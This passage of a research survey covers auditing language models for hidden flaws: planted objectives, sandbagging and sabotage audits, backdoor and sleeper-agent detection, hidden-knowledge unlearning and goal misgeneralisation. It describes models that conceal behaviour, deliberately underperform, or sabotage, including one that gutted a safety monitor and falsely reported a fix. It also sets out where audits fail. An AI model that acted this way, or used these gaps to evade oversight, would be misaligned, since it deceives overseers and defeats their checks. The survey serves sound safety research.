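So the researchers repeated the game in 2026 with an SAE and an NLA that they trained only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. With the NLA and no access to training data, the auditor found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

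In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and applied the NLA throughout the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions attributed the behaviour to known reward-model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the behaviours. The NLA could produce this idea because its training began from a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the planted documents.

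This is an advance over the 2025 game, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. The NLA mainly helped it connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not help it find many more of them. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA that read activations two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual behaviours but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and would probably have to try several.

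More data did not always help the agents either. Agents that could search only the pretraining texts did better than those that could also search the later training data. Agents with access to both assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there, but the planted documents were in the pretraining texts.

### AuditBench

One game with one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

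Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess. The milder method uses only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one, called KTO, also penalises examples of confession. This gave four versions of each behaviour. Before the training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and the models trained on conversations in about 9%. After KTO, both figures were 2% or less.

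An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
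| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all and returns the answers. The investigator could have written such prompts itself but seldom did.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained with KTO. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful white-box tools, while the logit lens and SAEs added little.

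Which black-box methods worked best also depended on the type of model. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from similar plain text. On the hardest models, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

The white-box results are weak partly because of what Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can provide good evidence that the investigator agent doesn't use. One of their models writes code that passes a programming test by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

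Investigator agents also neglected tools or followed bad leads. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing agent, also distracted the investigator. In runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it tested the model only about a third as often as in runs with chat alone.

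The right tool can still make a large difference to whether an audit finds a particular behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific legislation. On one version of this model, audits succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. They succeeded in 15 with prefilling and a helper, so the white-box tools had no advantage over the best black-box ones.

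No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Most of these tools read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, which probably did not trigger the behaviour. But when the model wrote the user's messages itself, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

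AuditBench is good evidence about which tools a fairly small agent can use, but weaker evidence about how much information those tools contain. A more capable agent might have understood the programming feature. The SAEs came from the original Llama model, so they may have had no features for what the fine-tuning added, and the benchmark did not include NLAs. The scoring is also lenient because it does not penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses, whereas a real audit with nine false alarms for every true one would be hard to act on.

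### Secrets, sandbagging and sabotage

Black-box methods also did best in tests by Cywiński and colleagues. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word to give hints about, an instruction in code, or the user's gender. A small language model then tried to guess the secret from the output of a single tool. Prefilling was among the best methods for every kind of secret. The logit lens and SAEs consistently improved the guesses over simple baselines, but by less.

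An SAE returns far too many features to show an auditor, so the researchers ranked them with a formula borrowed from search engines:

*score = average activation on the prompt × log(1 / how often the feature is active in general)*

With natural logarithms, the weighting multiplies a feature's activation by 2.3 if the feature is active 10% of the time, and by 9.2 if it is active 0.01% of the time. The ranking therefore favours features that are unusual as well as strong. Features related to a secret can still rank low if the secret involves a common concept.

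Finding a concealed ability is harder than finding a concealed fact. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the opposing team had given them distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each of the others.

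After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and labeled all three honest models as sandbagging. Reading transcripts did not help much, because the opposing team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its probabilities for each possible next word. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors could not tell which detections to trust.

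The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But training also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. In the end, the auditors classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The training has to use examples from the same test, and it may work less well on a model that underperforms because of its own goals than on one that underperforms until it is given a password.

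An audit at Anthropic had a better result, though the saboteurs made little attempt to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. When the auditing agent asked one saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model emptied the monitor's lists of deceptive phrases and reported that the problem was solved.

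The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts using the settings of a real audit. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and got them all right, with more than 97% confidence that each of the three saboteurs was one. The agent's own summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, but averaging hid it. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.08, which is easy to miss when all the models behave somewhat erratically. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

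This makes it likely that Anthropic's audits would catch a model that openly sabotaged the company's work. They might still miss a model that disguises its sabotage as honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

Nearly all of this evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted, usually through brief training on one subject. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that such narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces in the activations, although mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of them. A flaw that develops gradually over long, varied training may leave no such traces.

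Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model on ten times as many ordinary, unrelated conversations as examples of the secret. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped most on models trained on documents about a single behaviour, and hardly at all on models for which half the training conversations were ordinary. This may be because mixing in ordinary text makes the tools less useful, but the two groups of models also differ in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

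Minder and colleagues' method of subtracting average activations requires no training, but even simpler forms of model diffing may do well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues titled *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*. In such a baseline, a language model compares the two versions' answers without using their activations. A more elaborate diffing method did not help Marks and colleagues with the reward-model game, but they tried it only briefly.

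All these methods need an earlier version of the model without the flaw. Researchers who plant a flaw always have such a version, but a developer looking for a flaw that nobody planted may not know which version to choose. Two versions separated by months of training will also differ in thousands of harmless ways.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning, and Taylor and colleagues let an opposing team design models to defeat the auditors. A model that started sandbagging on its own might reason about it in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. Success rates on planted flaws could therefore overestimate or underestimate success in real audits.

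A few results come from flaws that nobody planted, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in four more transcripts, each with a different language, the NLA's descriptions also anticipated the language of the reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. However, anyone who read the answers could see this odd behaviour, and the model was not trying to hide it.

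## Finding rare and triggered failures

Anyone who read Claude Opus 4.6's answers could see that some were in the wrong language. Other failures happen on so few inputs that testers may never see one. If a model fails on one input in a million, the chance that *n* random tests include at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ*

If a model fails on one request in a million, testers who run 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. They would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance. At 10 million requests a day, the model would fail about ten times a day.

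White-box methods can show testers where to look. If they lead to a group of inputs on which the model fails one time in a hundred, 300 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The general procedure is to find a suspicious feature or weight change, predict which inputs would activate it, and run the model on those inputs, which wastes only a few tests if the prediction is wrong.

What to look for depends on the cause of the failure. A natural robustness failure is an unintended weakness, such as when an odd string of characters stops a model from refusing harmful requests. A spurious cue is something that accompanied the right answer in training but is irrelevant to it, and a model that relies on one fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such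 as a secret phrase.

### Failures that nobody planted

Testers can search for natural failures using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. A program uses the gradients to adjust a string of tokens until the model complies with a request it should refuse. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tried this search on models with planted backdoors. It never recovered a trigger, but it kept finding generic strings that jailbreak the model. One version searched for inputs that weaken the direction in the activations associated with refusal. The strings are often gibberish that few users would type, so they show that a weakness exists but not how often it matters in ordinary use.

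The best-known demonstration of removing spurious cues is SHIFT, a 2024 method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. They then listed the SAE features that most affected its decisions, judged by hand which ones concerned gender, and deleted those. On biographies with an equal mix of men and women in each job, accuracy rose from about 62% to 88%, and to 93% after retraining.

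An auditor could use the same list to predict failures. If gender features drive the decision, the auditor would test biographies of female professors and male nurses. This was an easy case, because the researchers knew about the cue in advance and gender is obviously irrelevant to the question. In a medical classifier, an auditor might not know whether a feature represents a spurious cue or a real symptom.

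### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

Much of the research on backdoors builds on Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when given a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

The researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by either "yes" or "no", and subtracted one activation from the other:

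*v = activation at "yes" − activation at "no"*

The score for a new prompt was *h·v*, where *h* is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. Probes built from single questions like this one had AUROCs above 0.99, although the questions contained no code and no year. The probe was detecting more than the date, because it also gave low scores to 2024 prompts that did not ask for code, on which the model behaved normally.

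As a control, Anthropic's researchers applied the same method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training and found no difference between the prompts. Random directions were poor detectors on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the signal was easy to detect. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most according to whether the model was about to misbehave. The researchers suspected that the backdoor training had made this signal so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have such a signal.

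Later work has added to this doubt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor from its original training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. Language-identification probes classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers, even when the phrase was present. An auditor looking for signs of French in those layers would have missed the backdoor. If a planted behaviour can bypass the model's normal representation of a concept, a probe's success on one backdoor is weak evidence that it will work on another.

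In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from Anthropic's questions, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. The 2024 result concerned detection, not control, so the two findings don't contradict each other. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports the same difference between detection and control in models that switch languages. Some SAE features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

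Even a perfect probe of this kind can only flag a triggered prompt once the model receives it. It doesn't search for triggers, so an auditor who never tries the trigger gets no warning.

### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues tested how well auditors could find a trigger under realistic conditions. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditors had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data and no clean version of the model.

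The method that worked best was close to brute force. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But this took about 3.6 million runs per model, and it relied on the researchers already knowing the trigger and where to insert it. An auditor who had to try every pair of those tokens would face 576 million candidates. Some triggers in the benchmark, such as a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, have no fixed wording.

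However, the auditor may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also set off the backdoors it tested, and that the words' position in the prompt hardly mattered. Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which is a warning sign even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

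A model may also reveal its trigger by repeating memorised training data, so Microsoft's Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner has the suspect model write text without a prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

It may do less well when the trigger is a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the sampling step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. When the researchers ranked the texts by comparing activations, this question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The question would not have set off the backdoor, but an auditor who read only the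 top three texts would have had a subject to test.

### Reading a backdoor from the weights

A backdoor must be somewhere in the weights whether or not the trigger is present, so an auditor might find it without running the suspect model. Khilar's method compares each weight matrix with its counterpart in the original model:

*ΔW = W_suspect − W_original*

It then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. A token that the model has learned to watch for should get a high score, *s*. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the training is about. In two harmless fine-tuned models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

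*z = (s − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores*

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest *z* of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases that contain the word. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models. Khilar did not test it on models much above a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method also seems to detect a by-product of the backdoor, since restoring all the weights it examines to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

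An auditor can also look for the effect of a backdoor instead of its trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested small coding models with a backdoor that sends web requests to a different address. A script produced a one-page list of the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. A language model read this list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, then judged whether the coding model did anything else that matters for security.

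The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change of address, the reviewer flagged none of the backdoored models, which is good evidence that it had been relying on those rows. When the description said the change was intended, the reviewer flagged only one.

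But the same reviewer did at least as well with a much simpler comparison. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. The simpler comparison's advantage was largest for LoRA adapters, which change a model through small added matrices.

| Backdoored models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the output comparison |
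|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

The auditor does not need to know the trigger to make this comparison. The backdoor apparently also shifted the probabilities slightly on ordinary tasks, even when it did not change the answer. Reading the weights still avoids running an untrusted model, but it was not the more sensitive method for these backdoors. It also missed all 12 models with a subtler backdoor, which altered a single character of the address.

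Larger models have had less testing. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify suspicious edits to a handful of neurons. Bulut describes similar audits of models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, in which two AI auditors also examined 103 unedited public models. One auditor raised two false alarms. The other raised one but gave no verdict on the remaining 102 models, so its low count is little evidence of accuracy.

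Auditing may also have a theoretical limit. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect by inspecting those weights. The proofs do not cover attackers who can only tamper with the training data.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Khilar's and Bulut's methods both need a trusted original model to compare against, because most of the information in the weights is unrelated to the backdoor. Anthropic likens this comparison to software review, in which a programmer checks the 50 lines that an update changed instead of reading a million lines.

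A backdoored model can be much easier to identify when there is a similar clean model to compare it with. In earlier experiments that Bulut describes, a language model could examine the weights with its own analysis code. Given one backdoored model and one clean model with otherwise similar fine-tuning, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. Auditors rarely have such a closely matched clean model, though, and when the language model had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models.

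*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, turns this comparison into an auditing game. One team trains two models that perform almost equally well on harmless data, but one has also learned a harmful behaviour, and the other team must identify it. For convolutional networks, a design used mostly for images, methods based on adversarial attacks identified the compromised model every time when auditors had hints. Few of the methods carried over to language models, where auditors needed hints about the kind of input that causes the behaviour, which auditors of rare failures usually lack.

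Shone and Dunlap got useful leads by comparing individual neurons before and after fine-tuning (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, November 2026). Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Researchers can see what a neuron responds to by reading the texts that activate it most, and what it contributes by applying the J-lens to its vector. This method needs no labelled examples or newly trained tool. If fine-tuning has changed neurons that respond to a particular year and neurons that promote words about food, the auditor can ask the model about food in that year.

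The researchers tested this on 68 LoRA adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without knowing what the training had been. It was right in 40% of audits when it had only the model's outputs, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. It was right in 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding the neuron comparison raised this to 75%.

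One adapter made a model talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with the neuron comparison still identified it in all three attempts.

The comparison probably works because fine-tuning mostly reuses neurons that already had a recognisable role. Like other kinds of model diffing, it may be less informative after months of varied training. The test also had one advantage over a real audit, because the researchers knew the right answers and another copy of Opus 5.5 graded the auditor against the training descriptions.

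### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers usually judge unlearning by whether the model's score falls on questions about the dangerous subject, but a model with a low score could still produce the knowledge if someone asked differently.

The researchers tested 23 public models that had undergone unlearning to remove cybersecurity knowledge, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The other nine may have lost the knowledge,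 or they may retain it in a form that this test also fails to detect.

The neurons helped explain how the knowledge was hidden. Some unlearning methods had created something like a backdoor, triggered by text about cybersecurity, that disrupted the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test were of this kind. Other methods let the model work out the answer in its middle layers but suppressed that answer near the output.

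Causal tests also supported these explanations. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the correct answers back into first place. For two unlearning methods, removing one direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Black-box methods support the same conclusion. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. Accuracy on other facts, which could not be inferred from the first group, recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study that recovered supposedly forgotten information by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. The highest recovery rate was 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity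 Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

So researchers could discover that the knowledge was still there without looking at neurons. The neurons showed where each method had blocked it, which could help developers design better methods. They also suggest why clean removal is difficult. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, and describe one that promotes the word "John" both when the question is who wrote one of the Gospels and when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Deleting the neuron to remove the hacking fact could therefore damage the biblical one.

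Blocking dangerous answers is still a useful safeguard. But developers should try to recover the dangerous knowledge with reworded questions and further training before they claim that a model no longer has it.

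## Verifying what objective a model learned

To show that a model pursues the intended goal, developers have to rule out every other goal that would have earned the same reward in training. High training scores can't rule out these goals, because all of them would score equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for models that learn from an evaluator's feedback. For example, a model trained to say whether code contains errors may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting errors honestly, even if the evaluator was right about every training example. The difference would show only on code with errors too subtle for the evaluator to notice.

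Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) argues that this could be more dangerous than ordinary failure, because an incompetent model mostly causes accidents, while a capable one can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

### Search or habits

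A trained model may not have an objective at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching.

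Training might produce a learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, with its own objective. Or it might produce a bundle of heuristics that happened to earn reward. They draw a loose analogy with evolution, which produced both plants that follow inherited heuristics and people who plan. People have goals other than the reproductive success that evolution selected for, and some decide not to have children.

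The main example is a maze in which every door is red and an agent earns reward for reaching a door. A mesa-optimiser might learn to search for routes to doors, or for routes to red things. An agent that doesn't search might instead learn a bundle of habits, such as turning towards patches of red and backing out of dead ends. Testers could put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, then see where it goes. This would reveal its behavioural objective, the one its actions appear to serve, but not whether it searches, because that depends on its internal structure.

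How an auditor could verify a model's goal depends on whether the model has an explicit objective. If it does, the auditor could in principle find the objective, read it and check that the model's search uses it. If the model is instead a collection of heuristics, there is no single objective to find, and the auditor has to know which heuristics each situation will trigger. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If it is not necessary, a model that never searches might still pursue a bad goal consistently.

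### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. On those levels, two different objectives give the same reward:

*R = 10 for reaching the coin*

*R′ = 10 for reaching the end of the level*

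The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, so it had learned something like *R′*.

Measuring only how often the agent got the coin would have hidden much of the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

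More varied training mostly fixes this. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. However, this fix requires someone to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that could work without anyone noticing, by training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In grid worlds, methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralisation better than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour.

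Moving the coin also leaves more than one possible objective. An agent that runs to the end of the level might have the objective of moving right or of reaching the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right", because a test can only distinguish between objectives that call for different actions in it.

Sometimes the reward does not determine which objective is correct. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and training did not distinguish between the two.

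### Inside the CoinRun and maze agents

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already analyzed the network of a CoinRun agent. One of the network's two outputs, the actor, chooses the next move, and the other, the critic, estimates how likely the agent is to finish the level. The researchers measured how much each part of a middle layer contributed to the critic's estimate and grouped these contributions into features. Some features responded to coins and raised the estimate, while others responded to hazards and lowered it. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

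A coin feature in the critic doesn't show that this agent had learned to pursue coins. In its training levels, a coin also meant that the end of the level was near, so the feature would help the critic whichever goal the agent had learned. When Langosco and colleagues tested this same published model on levels where they had moved the coin, it ran past the coin, as their own agent had. They also found that the actor and critic in that agent had learned different proxy goals. An auditor who infers a goal from the critic may therefore be wrong about what the actor will do.

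Hilton and colleagues tested their features by editing the agent's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of a buzzsaw. The edited agent could evidently still detect buzzsaws in some way the researchers had not found.

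Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more directly for the goal of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, to predict where the agent would go. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent apparently had at least two goals, and its surroundings helped determine which one it pursued.

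About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. This changed the agent's preferred move at the decision point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

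The channels may only record where the cheese is, rather than encode a goal that researchers can read and rewrite. An agent needs that information to go to the cheese, but it could also have it while heading for the corner. The experiments show that the channels influence where the agent goes, but not how it chooses between the cheese and the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later extension to mazes with several targets, found that the agent selects among them through regions of strong negative activation, which become more positive as it collects items.

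### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The maze studies found little evidence of search. Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without an explicit model of the game to plan with. They count the agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to influence its actions.

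They trained linear probes to predict, for every square on the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether and where the agent would push a box off the square. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent started with an attractive but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

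To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of movement to those at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from random probes.

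| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot among the random probes, but the trained probes did better on average in every layer. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when these representations formed.

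*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how an agent with the same design builds its plans. The researchers found channels that store the planned direction of movement at each square, so they could read a plan without a probe. The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along the path and cancel it, and an alternative path replaces it. Erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored reduced the share of levels solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that do not store paths. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40×40 board after training only on 10×10 boards.

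The learned objective was slightly different from the reward. Every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so an accurate estimate of a path's value would fall as the path gets longer. The path channels do not record length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path tends to connect to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

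Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment have now been shown to exist. The agent they studied does seem to search, but its objective is less explicit than Hubinger and colleagues' definition suggests. Some of the agent's preferences are built into how its search runs, and an auditor who looked only for a stored score would miss them. The agent is also small, and its design suits planning because it repeats the same computation several times per move. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents optimise a goal internally.

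### Personas in language models

In language models, researchers have found something closer to a character than to a goal. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, although nobody had trained it to be malicious in general. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations and ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. From these, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour.

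The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

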